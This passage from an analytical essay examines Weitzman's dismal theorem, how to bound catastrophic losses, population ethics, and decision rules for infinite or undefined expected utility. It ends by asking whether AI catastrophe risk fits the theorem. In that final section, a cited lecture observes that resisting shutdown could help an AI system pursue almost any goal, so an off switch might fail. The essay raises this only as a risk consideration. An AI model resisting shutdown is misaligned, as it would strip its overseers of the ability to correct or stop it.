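where v is a positive number that everyone shares and φ (phi) differs between people. Those with a higher φ are more risk-averse. Nobody's utility can fall below −v^(−φ), which is finite.

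The total can still be infinite. Suppose v = 0.1 and the number of people declines with φ as exp(−φ), a simple case of the distribution Millner uses. If consumption falls to 20% of today's, v + C is 0.3, and each person's utility is about −3.33^φ. That is −3.3 for someone with φ = 1 and about −169,000 for someone with φ = 10. Each increase of 1 in φ multiplies the loss per person by 3.33 but divides the number of people by only 2.72. The contribution to the total therefore grows by 23% with each increase, and the sum over all values of φ is minus infinity.

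Total utility is finite only if the number of people shrinks faster than the loss grows. In this example, that requires 1/(v + C) to be less than 2.72, so consumption must be above 27% of today's. Many people live on less than that now. The infinity can arise without a fat tail in consumption or in φ, since the number of people falls exponentially. People's losses then have a fat tail, because they follow a power law with an infinite average.

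No actual population contains infinitely risk-averse people, so the real sum is finite. For 8 billion people, we can get a rough figure by cutting off the distribution at φ = 22.8, above which we would expect fewer than one person. Average utility is then about −500. Around 16 people have φ above 20, and they account for more than 40% of the total loss. A survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss all of them. Millner therefore doubts Nordhaus's inference that society's willingness to pay must be small because it spends little on asteroid defence. A few people make these decisions, and they are unlikely to include the most risk-averse.

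Millner concedes that critics can question the distribution of φ, the assumption that v is below 1 and the method of adding up utilities. The last is the most vulnerable. People's choices between gambles don't reveal the size of their utility, because multiplying someone's utility function by a positive number leaves those choices unchanged. If we multiply each person's utility by v^φ, everyone's worst possible outcome has a utility of −1, and the total can't fall below −1 per person. The social loss can therefore be infinite or bounded for the same people with the same attitudes to risk, depending on how society compares one person's loss with another's.

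## Does a cap based on the value of life give a usable number?

To make the answer finite, Weitzman uses the choices people make when they take riskier jobs for higher pay or buy safer cars. These choices show how much consumption people would give up for a slightly lower chance of dying. Weitzman treats a society that can lower the chance of its own end as facing the same kind of choice, and uses this trade-off to work out how bad the worst outcome can be. He admits that this may look artificial, but thinks the other ways of removing the infinity are more artificial.

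### From a price on risk to a consumption floor

Weitzman gives death a utility of 0 and counts everyone at or below the floor D as dead. Above the floor, utility is

U(C) = [D^(1−η) − C^(1−η)] / (η − 1),

which is the usual function with constant relative risk aversion, shifted so that it reaches 0 at D. Suppose someone whose consumption is 1 must accept a small probability q of death, and receives extra consumption A in return. She is exactly compensated if

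(1 − q) × U(1 + A) = U(1).

When q is small, the risk costs her about q × U(1), while the extra consumption gains her about A × U′(1). Marginal utility is 1 at today's consumption, so A = q × U(1). The catastrophe value λ is the compensation per unit of risk, A/q, and therefore equals U(1). (The game theorists Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz had introduced the same ratio of utility to marginal utility in 1977, to measure people's fear of losing everything.) Setting C = 1 in the utility function and solving for D gives

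D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

With η = 2, this is 1/(1 + λ). The floor is about 1% of present consumption if λ is 100, and about 0.1% if λ is 1,000. For people who consume $50,000 a year, that is $495 or $50 a year.

The floor also depends heavily on η. At λ = 100, it is 0.04% of present consumption if η is 1.5 and 7% if η is 3. The method doesn't work for an η well below 1. At η = 0.5, for example, U(1) can't exceed 2 however low the floor is, so a life could never be worth more than two years' consumption.

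### What is it worth to remove a 0.5% risk?

Weitzman's example is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, with η = 2 and λ = 1,000. Society would give up a share w of its consumption to remove the risk, where

U(1 − w) = (1 − q) × U(1).

At η = 2, utility is 1 + λ − 1/C, and the equation simplifies to

w = qλ / (1 + qλ).

Here qλ is 5, so society would pay 5/6 of its consumption, or 83%. The answer is finite, but it depends on λ. The 83% and the floors for λ = 100 and λ = 1,000 are Weitzman's figures. The other figures in the table come from applying the formulas for w and D to other values.

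| Catastrophe value λ | Consumption floor | Payment, as a share of one year's consumption | Payment spread over 40 years, as a share of each year's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 56% |

The payment is much less sensitive to η than the floor is. With λ at 1,000, the payment is 92% if η is 1.5 and 70% if η is 3.

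The 83% is a share of a single year's consumption, not a permanent sacrifice, because Weitzman takes λ as a multiple of *annual* consumption. The last column instead uses forty years of consumption as the unit. A λ of 1,000 years' consumption is then 25 units, and people would pay 11% of consumption each year.

Changing the unit also raises the floor. With η = 2 and λ = 100, the forty-year version puts the floor at 29% of normal consumption, so living on a quarter of today's consumption would count as death. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, remark that most people would far prefer such a life to death. With these parameters, Weitzman's function therefore gives a believable floor only if it assigns the whole value of a life to a single year.

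The example also keeps the chance of ruin at 0.5% for every λ. This makes sense for an event that kills everyone. But if consumption can fall by any amount, a higher λ also lowers the floor, which consumption is then less likely to reach. In the earlier example with ten degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 hardly changes the price of a sure future unit, so an analyst with those beliefs could use a very rough estimate of λ. With a scale of 1, the same change roughly triples the price. Weitzman's warning that the result remains highly sensitive to the cap is therefore right in the second case but not in the first.

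### How large is λ?

Weitzman's figure of 100 comes from surveys of value-of-life studies, and he hopes only that it is accurate to within a factor of ten. Martin and Pindyck report that typical estimates are 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7. They count a lifetime as roughly 40 years of consumption, so the range is 120 to 400 times annual consumption. The EPA's value, $9.7 million in 2017 dollars, was about 240 times the $41,000 that the average American then consumed. A study of American soldiers' decisions to re-enlist found a value of only $3 million to $4 million, or roughly 75 to 100 times annual consumption. Across the range from 75 to 400, the payment to remove a 0.5% risk varies from 27% to 67% of a year's consumption.

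A government may not need a more precise figure. If removing the 0.5% risk costs 1% of one year's consumption, it is worthwhile for any λ above about 2, which is far below every estimate. If it costs half a year's consumption, it is worthwhile only if λ is above 200, and the studies don't establish whether λ is that high.

The range understates the uncertainty, though, because the studies examine small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and Martin and Pindyck expect people to pay much more per unit of risk to avoid a likely death. They also note that the value of a statistical life, multiplied by a country's population, can easily exceed everything the country will produce over the next 40 years. Weitzman's formula avoids this by letting marginal utility rise as people pay, but the answer then depends on the shape of the utility function far from where anyone has measured it. With η = 2 and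 λ = 100, for instance, the function implies that no amount of money would persuade anyone to accept a 1% chance of death, because utility can never exceed 101, and 99% of 101 is slightly less than the 100 a person already has.

Evidence at ordinary incomes also counts against the function. With η = 2, it implies that halving a person's consumption cuts the monetary value she places on her life to a quarter. The estimates that Martin and Pindyck cite suggest that this value rises much more slowly with income. Their elasticity is 0.5 to 0.6, so halving income should reduce the value only to about 70%. Martin and Pindyck note that such a low elasticity is inconsistent with an η above 1, which Weitzman's floor requires. If the function is wrong between $25,000 and $50,000 a year, there is little reason to trust it at $495.

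### Is the end of everyone worse than the sum of the deaths?

Weitzman regards 100 as a starting point. He says λ should represent something like the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, and presumes that this is much higher than the value of one person's life relative to her consumption. The obvious reason is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

How much this adds depends on the discount rate. Suppose that a new generation, as large and as well off as the present one, would arrive every 25 years indefinitely. If society values their lives like those of people alive today but discounts them by 1% a year, the total loss is about 4.5 times the loss to the present generation, and λ rises from 100 to about 450. At a discount rate of 0.1%, λ rises to about 4,000. The payment to remove a 0.5% risk is then 69% of a year's consumption at the higher discount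 rate and 95% at the lower one. The dispute over discounting therefore remains central if λ includes future generations, although Weitzman had suggested that catastrophe makes it secondary.

A related argument is that extinction leaves no survivors to rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that this assumes the population would recover from the smaller catastrophe. They checked the assumption against three models of how people decide to have children.

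Only the Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population, clearly implies that the population would recover. Recovery is unlikely if social norms determine family size. In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of fertility, a temporary shock can also leave the population permanently smaller. For example, if a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, each survivor has as much capital as before and so no economic reason to have more children. A disaster that kills half of all people would then also halve every later generation.

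In that case, future generations are a reason to raise the value of every life lost in a large catastrophe, but not to add a special premium for extinction. But nobody has observed fertility after the loss of 99% of humanity, so these models are a weak guide to the case that matters most for λ.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue against basing government policy on the value of all future generations. Cost-benefit analysis measures what present citizens would pay, and most citizens care only a limited amount about whether future people exist. A policy that treated their non-existence as an overwhelming loss would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and no democratic government could sustain it. They therefore apply the ordinary US values for a life, from about $7 million to $16.5 million, to catastrophes that would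 kill at least 5 billion people. They would accept a modest increase because death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is especially unpleasant, much as some agencies have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer.

This is a good reason for a government to use an ordinary λ, but it doesn't show that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves. An ordinary λ also doesn't make extinction a minor matter. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes this point for people who see little or no value in creating new lives. When the essay was published, extinction would still have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths.

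People also don't seem to place extra value on preventing deaths that happen together. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 100 people and another has a 1% chance of killing 10,000. Both kill 100 people on average, and someone who prefers the first is averse to catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of people's attitudes to various social risks and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it. This is a reason not to raise λ merely because many people would die at once. It doesn't settle how much to add for the loss of future generations, because that depends on what is lost rather than how deaths are grouped.

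### Who counts after a catastrophe?

If consumption fell close to zero, most people would die, yet Weitzman's model has no term for the size of the population. Millner argues that the model makes sense only under average utilitarianism, where an outcome's value is the average utility of the people alive in it. He thinks Weitzman and his critics both assume average utilitarianism without saying so.

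Average utilitarianism has strange implications after a disaster. If survivors have an average utility of −10, where 0 is a life just worth living, adding a person at −5 raises the average and so counts as an improvement. People whom a choice doesn't affect can also change the ranking. An outcome with one person at 4 ranks above an outcome with two people at 3. But if both outcomes also include the same person at −10, the averages become −3 and −1.3, and the second outcome ranks higher.

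The usual alternative is to add up everyone's utility, as DICE does. But then a large enough population with lives barely worth living counts as better than a smaller population that is very well off. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

Millner proposes critical-level utilitarianism, which values an outcome at

N × (average utility − α),

where N is the number of people and α is a positive critical level. Adding a person improves the outcome only if her utility is above α. This avoids the problems above but creates another. If α is 2, a million people at 1 have a total value of −1 million, while ten people at −1 have a total value of −30. The ten people in misery then rank above a million people whose lives are worth living. Millner accepts this as the least bad compromise.

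Critical-level utilitarianism gives catastrophes less weight because few people survive to experience the worst of them. Suppose average utility falls as −C^(1−η) when consumption C approaches zero, and the population shrinks as C^θ. Total utility is their product, which is proportional to C^(θ+1−η) and stays finite if θ is above η − 1. With η = 2 and θ = 2, a fall to 1% of today's consumption gives an average utility of −100 but leaves only 1 person in 10,000 alive, so the total is −0.01 per person now living. With θ = 0.5, a tenth of the population survives and the total is −10, and the loss keeps growing as consumption falls further. Millner thinks the population would probably shrink faster than any power of consumption, which would keep the total finite. He concedes that only a bounded utility function guarantees this.

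Survivors' suffering then no longer dominates the calculation, but society still needs to value the people who are gone. If utility is 0 at Weitzman's floor, each person today has a utility of λ, and the loss from extinction is λ − α per person. The payment formula is the same as before, with λ − α in place of λ. With η = 2 and λ = 100, a critical level α equal to the utility of living on 2% of today's consumption lowers the payment for removing a 0.5% risk from 33% to 20% of a year's consumption. A critical level set at 9% of today's consumption lowers it to 5%. For people who now consume $50,000 a year, these two levels are about $1,000 and $4,500.

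Wage studies can't measure α. Millner calls it an ethical judgement that a society should make through public debate. Martin and Pindyck reject a version of the approach partly because they see no obvious way to set a minimum level of consumption for a tolerable life. They instead use the value of a statistical life to convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption. They find that society would give up more than 10% of its consumption every year from now on to remove the risk of pandemics. Most people survive such a disaster, so the estimate doesn't require a value for the end of humanity.

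Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) compared climate policies that change the probability of early extinction in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*. They used a family of welfare functions in which additional people can count for less as the population grows. The most ambitious policy did best when the welfare function favoured large populations and had a low aversion to inequality, though the effect of inequality aversion reversed in some cases. Greater aversion to inequality makes a sacrifice by the present generation count for less, but it also reduces the benefit of avoiding extinction. In models like these, η measures inequality aversion as well as risk aversion, so a higher η can weaken the case for preventing extinction once the loss has a limit, even though it makes the infinity harder to avoid in Weitzman's original model.

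## What can guide a choice when expected utility is infinite or undefined?

Floors, bounds and critical levels keep expected utility finite, but each needs a number that nobody can measure well. A decision maker who accepts none of them needs some other way to compare options. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through games of chance, where the probabilities are known and only the rule for choosing is in doubt.

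### Two games that defeat averaging

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2^n units of utility if that happens on toss n. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible stopping point adds 1 to expected utility, and the total is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, compare this with the Petrograd game, which always gives one unit more. Petrograd is plainly better, but its expected utility is also infinite, so comparing expectations alone can't rank it higher.

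Weitzman's problem is similar, but with losses instead of gains. Two climate policies can both have an expected utility of minus infinity, even if one leaves people better off in every possible future.

The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised a worse case, the Pasadena game. The player wins 2^n/n units if the first heads comes on an odd toss and loses 2^n/n units if it comes on an even one. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

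1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which adds up to about 0.69 in this order. But the wins alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity, so the total depends on the order. Taking two losses after every win gives about 0.35, and other orders give any number we like. Nothing in the game says which order is right, so its expected utility is undefined rather than infinite. Adding one unit to every payoff makes the game better but still doesn't give it an expectation.

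### How common are such cases?

The problem extends beyond these games, which may look contrived. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for a sufficiently open-minded agent with unbounded utility, the expected utility of every choice is undefined.

De Blanc's agent treats the world as an unknown rule that turns each action into an outcome. It gives some probability to every rule that fits the data so far and that a program could compute. These probabilities can shrink quickly from one rule to the next, but no faster than some computable function. If utility is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every action is undefined.

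The reason is that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose a program's probability halves with each extra bit of length. A program of 100 characters, or 800 bits, then has a probability of about 1 in 10^241, yet it can print a number with far more than 10^241 digits. As programs get longer, the largest outcome they can produce grows faster than any computable function, so multiplying outcomes by their probabilities never makes the terms shrink to zero. More data don't help, because for any finite set of observations, some programs reproduce all of them and then produce an extreme outcome.

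This resembles the dismal theorem, where finite data also can't rule out the hypotheses that matter most. But Weitzman's analyst is unsure only about the scale of one distribution, and a prior that falls fast enough gives her a finite answer. De Blanc's agent would need a prior that either falls faster than every computable function or excludes some computable hypotheses. Bounding utility also makes expected utility finite for de Blanc's agent, but Weitzman's expected marginal utility can be infinite even when utility has a lower bound.

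De Blanc's result is more general but less useful to someone arguing for climate policy. It applies equally to cutting emissions, ignoring them and doing something unrelated, so it gives no reason to worry about one danger more than another.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory that handles tiny probabilities sensibly without bounding utility has a serious drawback.

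In one thought experiment, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth accepting. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability below 1 in 10^21, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

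There are three ways to respond. On a *reckless* theory, one should accept the final ticket and, in general, trade any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. On a *timid* theory, one should refuse some swap along the way, however much the devil raises the prize and however little he lowers the probability. The third response is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which makes "better than" intransitive. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option aside.

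The choice between recklessness and timidity also arises for losses. Constant relative risk aversion with η above 1 is reckless about losses, as Nordhaus's asteroid example showed. The bounded utility functions that economists propose are timid about them.

Timidity has stranger consequences than ignoring the risk from asteroids. If total value has an upper limit, the value of helping people today depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could then be almost worthless if enough wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

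A lower limit also makes people seek risk among terrible outcomes. Suppose 10^10 years of misery is very close to the worst possible value, and someone faces a coin toss between that and a pleasant hour. They should then accept lengthening the possible misery to 10^80 years in exchange for adding one second to the possible pleasant hour. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses even less plausible than timidity about gains.

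Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinity. If a small chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any sure good, so is the same chance of an infinite prize. A reckless civilisation would therefore keep spending nearly everything on the search for infinite value, even if it thought such value almost certainly impossible.

Being unsure which moral theory is right doesn't solve the problem either, at least for someone who handles that uncertainty using expected utility. Under fairly weak conditions, their utility is a weighted sum of the utilities in the theories they find credible. If one of those utilities is unbounded, so is the sum, however small the weight. Weitzman's advice to average over models had the same problem.

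### Wilkinson's case for recklessness

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept recklessness because the alternatives are worse. Wilkinson doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are trustworthy enough to support the obvious objection that this is absurd. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

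The argument that Wilkinson considers most damaging to timidity involves ancient history. Suppose someone wants the total value of everything that ever happens to be as high as possible. She can add 1 unit for certain, or take a 1% chance of adding 1,000. She is timid, and thinks no prize at 1% is better than the sure unit. (A real timid person would say this only about much smaller probabilities, but the argument is the same.)

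The total also includes the value of whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which she can't change and knows little about. Suppose her uncertainty about that value follows a Cauchy distribution with a median of 0 and a scale of 100 units. This distribution is a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails so fat that it has no average. The table gives the chance that the total reaches various levels.

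| Total value of at least | With the sure unit | With the 1% chance of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 96.83% | 96.84% |
| 0 | 50.32% | 50.47% |
| 100 | 25.16% | 25.71% |
| 1,000 | 3.18% | 3.64% |

The gamble is more likely to reach each of these levels, and every other level too. This is called stochastic dominance. Almost every decision theory, timid or not, accepts that a dominant option is better, so she should take the gamble.

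Now suppose she could first spend years on archaeology and learn exactly how valuable the Indus Valley civilisation was. Whatever she found would only add a known constant to both options, so she would go back to preferring the sure unit. She must therefore take the gamble knowing that any discovery would change her mind. She could avoid this by letting the constant affect her ranking, but then what she ought to do today would depend directly on what happened in the Bronze Age.

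Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that reckless people have the same problem. Suppose a reckless person must choose between St Petersburg and an independent game of Petrograd. They choose Petrograd because it is better by stochastic dominance. But any result it yields will be finite, and once they know the result, they would rather have an unplayed St Petersburg game. So they too make a choice that they would reverse whatever they learned. If we may never choose in that way, recklessness is false, and if we sometimes may, the Indus Valley argument for it is much weaker.

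I think the reply is successful against the argument, but it doesn't rescue timidity.

 Russell leaves open whether recklessness is true, and concludes that every consistent view is very strange.

Others don't find recklessness believable. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett accepts that first reactions to small probabilities are unreliable, but says that the more he reflects on recklessness, the more convinced he becomes that it is wrong. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen lists another objection, which is that reckless people are vulnerable to money pumps. These are series of attractive trades that leave them worse off overall.

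### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest alternative is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The St Petersburg game is then worth 9 units with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, because only the first nine stopping points count, and 19 units with a threshold of 1 in a million.

In this simple form, the rule depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, and the probability of each may be below it. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties.

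The repaired rule always gives a finite price in Weitzman's model, but Weitzman would object that the threshold is arbitrary. The choice of threshold affects the price much more in some cases than in others. In the earlier example with ten degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5, ignoring the worst 1 in 2,000 outcomes gives a price of 1.9 for a sure future unit, and ignoring only the worst 1 in 48,000 gives 2.0. With a scale of 1, the same two thresholds give about 17 and 49.

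The philosopher Nick Smith defends ignoring small probabilities. He argues that people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any rule must tolerate small errors. Wilkinson answers that the threshold would then need a margin of error as well. If we may ignore anything below 1 in a million, we may also ignore anything below 2 in a million, then 3 in a million, and eventually everything.

Any sharp threshold also produces odd rankings near it. A chance of human extinction just below the threshold would count as less serious than a chance of one death just above it. A government that judged each risk separately could also ignore a thousand independent hazards that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the country, even though together they would have about a 9.5% chance of doing so.

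### Widening the range of outcomes

Another approach, which economists call an overtaking rule, is to compare two options over a limited range of outcomes, where both expectations are finite, and then widen the range step by step. If one option eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, it counts as better. This rule ranks Petrograd above St Petersburg, because Petrograd leads by half a unit when the range covers one toss, three quarters when it covers two, and nearly one unit when it covers many.

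The result can depend on how we widen the range of outcomes. For example, the Pasadena game can rank above or below a sure payoff of half a unit. If we add the game's outcomes in the order of the tosses, the total approaches 0.69 and the game ranks higher. If we add two losses for every win, the total approaches 0.35 and the sure payoff ranks higher.

Climate policy has a natural order, from lower temperatures to higher ones, but the overtaking rule may still fail to find a best policy. Millner used an overtaking argument when he raised the temperature limit step by step, and it led to giving up all present consumption. As the limit rises, the benefit of spending slightly more grows without bound, while the cost stays finite as long as people today have some consumption left.

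But with η above 1, which his infinite case requires, giving up everything makes today's utility minus infinity at every temperature limit, so that policy ranks below all the others. If extra spending thins the tail, spending 90% is better than spending 80%, 99% is better than 90%, and so on for every share below 100%. The overtaking rule can rank these policies even though the government has no best one to choose. This is what Nordhaus means by strong tail dominance.

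### Letting background uncertainty decide

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes stochastic dominance as the whole of decision theory, so a choice is irrational only if some other option dominates it. This rule handles Petrograd easily, but it seems far too weak for ordinary life. Taken by themselves, neither the sure unit nor the 1% chance of 1,000 units dominates the other, so either choice would be permissible.

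The Indus Valley table shows how background uncertainty can change this. Neither total has an expected value, because the Cauchy distribution has none, yet one dominates the other. Here the fat tail helps to rank the options.

This is because the 1% gamble can reduce the chance that the total falls below some very low level by at most 1% of that chance. If the background follows a bell curve, the sure unit reduces the chance by a growing proportion as the level gets lower, so it eventually does better and the gamble can't dominate. With the Cauchy distribution in the table, the sure unit never reduces the chance by more than about 0.7%. Exponential tails also allow the gamble to dominate if they are wide enough.

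The less likely a gamble is to succeed, the more background uncertainty is needed before Tarsney's theory requires people to choose it over a sure payoff. By Wilkinson's account, a Cauchy background is enough if its scale is at least the sure payoff divided by the gamble's probability of success. If the sure payoff is one unit, a scale of 100 units is enough for a 1% chance, and a scale of a billion units is enough for a chance of 1 in a billion. *Exceeding Expectations* establishes the general pattern, so Tarsney's theory can closely follow expected value in ordinary choices while permitting people to refuse the most extreme gambles.

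Dominance can also leave many choices open. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to say that nothing is rationally better unless it dominates, and would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. Climate policy is a hard case either way, because cutting emissions makes people slightly poorer in most futures and much better off in the worst ones, so neither option dominates without Tarsney's background uncertainty. That uncertainty must also be independent of the choice, whereas policy might change the fat tail that worries Weitzman.

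### Preparing for the worst case

If the probabilities are too unreliable to use, a government could ignore them and follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose consumption will be either 100 or 0, with unknown probabilities, if the government does nothing, and 60 for certain if it pays for protection. Under maximin, the government would pay for protection, because the worst outcome is then 60 instead of 0.

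Maximin would still recommend protection if the price left people with a consumption of 1, and even if the danger were almost certainly imaginary. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein therefore thinks it is a bad rule for most regulation. He finds it attractive mainly when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, and even then he sees a difficulty if protection is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. Applying those limits requires a judgment about how much protection is worth, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Maximin also can't choose between two policies that have the same worst outcome, as they would if neither could stop the largest asteroids.

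Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, quotes Weitzman as saying that the dismal theorem embodies a "generalized precautionary principle". Weitzman's form of precaution still uses expected utility, but it forces the decision maker to state openly how much avoiding catastrophe is worth. Frank argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to report uncertainty honestly, and that they probably violate it if they leave out the tail. His argument supports reporting the tail to governments, but it doesn't provide a rule for how they should respond.

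### Avoiding ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reject cost-benefit analysis for actions that might cause irreversible harm on a global scale. They would forbid such an action until its supporters show with near scientific certainty that it is safe. They accept cost-benefit analysis for local or recoverable harms. They would therefore severely restrict genetically modified crops, but not nuclear energy, whose harms they consider more limited and better understood.

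Their main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but a society that takes 10,000 such risks has a 63% chance of ruin, and one that takes 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. A rule that accepts each risk separately therefore leads to almost certain disaster.

This is a good objection to judging every risk in isolation, but it doesn't show that a single small risk is unacceptable. The conclusion also depends on the risk staying the same. If a society learns from experience and halves the risk each time, starting from 1 in 10,000, its total chance of ruin stays below 1 in 5,000 however long it continues.

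Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin has an infinite cost because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh any real chance of it. To avoid forbidding everything, they treat some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations that the Earth has survived for billions of years. Their principle therefore also needs a threshold, and people who disagree about genetically modified crops are likely to disagree about whether the risk from those crops falls below it.

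The principle is least useful when every option carries some risk of ruin. A new crop might damage ecosystems worldwide, while banning it might make a global famine more likely. If both losses are infinite, both expected losses are infinite too, however much their probabilities differ. The government could instead choose the option with the lower probability of ruin, but that rule would require it to give up 99% of consumption even to reduce the probability by 1 in 10^20.

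## Does uncertainty about AI catastrophe have the form the theorem requires?

Both sides of the climate dispute mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so disasters, including asteroids, pandemics and nuclear proliferation, whose worst case might compare with that of climate change. Nordhaus named "robotic enslavement" as an exotic possibility that gives economists a reason to keep studying tail risks even if climate change doesn't fit the theorem. Weitzman also proposed a rule for comparing dangers, which we can apply to AI.

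### How much do we know about each danger?

In the theorem, the tail gets thinner as the sum of data (n) and prior knowledge (k) rises. Weitzman uses n and k loosely to ask how far experience and background knowledge limit the worst case.

Genetically modified crops have a high k. Countless mutations have arisen in nature over millions of years and very few survived, so genes that people select for their own purposes are unlikely to take over in the wild. Breeders can also add "terminator genes" that stop the plants from reproducing. Large asteroids have a high n, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. An asteroid of a size that hits once in 100 million years has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of hitting in the next two centuries. Weitzman's 1% probability of warming above 20°C is about 5,000 times higher (he rounds this to 10,000). He gives climate change a low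 n and a low k, and admits that the ranking may be little more than intuition.

AI seems to belong in the same category as climate change. Its n is low because new systems quickly replace the ones in the record. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, estimates that the length of task coding agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an incident from two years ago involved a system that could handle tasks only about a sixty-fourth as long as today's systems can.

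AI catastrophe also has a low k. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, contrasts house fires, whose annual chance of about 1 in 300 is estimated from long runs of data, with species-ending risks, for which estimates rest on sparse evidence, models and judgement. AI also lacks a dependable equivalent of the terminator gene. The lecture points out that resisting shutdown may help a system achieve almost any goal, so an off switch could fail exactly when people need it.

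But the rule mixes up two kinds of ignorance. Weitzman's asteroid comparison is about how likely a disaster is, while his theorem is about how quickly probability falls as the loss grows. We could know almost nothing about how likely a disaster is and still not get the theorem's infinite result.

### An uncertain probability is not enough

Suppose an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and the loss if it happens is a fixed, finite amount L, such as the death of everyone now alive. Nobody knows its probability p. Then

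expected loss for a given p = pL,

expected loss overall = E[pL] = L × E[p] ≤ L.

Expected loss depends only on the average of p, which can't exceed 1. One analyst may be sure that p is 5%. Another may think there is a 90% chance that p is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 45.5%, which also averages 5%. Both have the same expected loss. With Weitzman's utility function, η = 2 and a catastrophe value λ of 100, both would give up 83% of one year's consumption to remove the risk. But the second analyst has more to gain from research that would reveal the true p before she pays.

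Uncertainty about the spread s has a different effect from uncertainty about a probability, which can't exceed 1. The price of a sure future unit grows exponentially with s, and s has no upper limit. The dismal theorem therefore applies to "deeply uncertain" AI risk only if the uncertainty also covers how bad the outcome could be, and there is no limit to how bad it could be.

(Nordhaus's asteroid is a different case. The infinity there comes from the utility function, and would remain even if everyone knew p exactly.)

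### Damage short of extinction

AI disasters could range from a local accident to the death of nearly everyone. Suppose that, among events that kill at least 50 people, the chance of at least x deaths is (50/x)^a. The tail is fatter when a is lower. The number of deaths can't exceed the world's population, about 8 billion, so the average is finite for every a. The average is 150 deaths per event at a = 1.5, about 1,000 at a = 1, and about 1.3 million at a = 0.5.

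The exponent makes an enormous difference, but the cap doesn't cause the trouble that Weitzman's consumption floor does, because we know roughly how many people there are, while nobody knows where to put the floor. The loss is bounded without any philosophical assumption if we count it in deaths of people now alive.

Survivors might also become very poor, and in this respect AI is no different from climate change. The theorem applies if the logarithm of their consumption has a fat tail and risk aversion stays constant however low their consumption falls. But if they can't be worse off than dead, the loss per person can't exceed λ.

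### Lost future generations

Extinction is a fixed loss only if we leave out future people. The Australian Treasury's lecture treats it as the loss of everything that would have followed. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, the lost future adds nothing to the loss, because people who never exist aren't harmed. On the total view, which counts all the worthwhile lives that would have been lived, the lost future may add far more than the deaths do.

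A simple version of the lecture's welfare formula shows when this amount is finite. Let each year of humanity's existence be worth u, let society discount the future by δ a year, and let h be the yearly chance that something else ends humanity anyway. The value of continuing is then about

u / (δ + h).

Suppose each year humanity survives is worth u, and the annual risk of extinction is h. With a discount rate of 1%, the value of the future can't exceed 100u, however small h is. With no discounting, the expected value is u/h, and uncertainty about h can make its average infinite. For example, if h is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1%, the average of 1/h is infinite, because at values of h near zero humanity would be expected to last an extremely long time.

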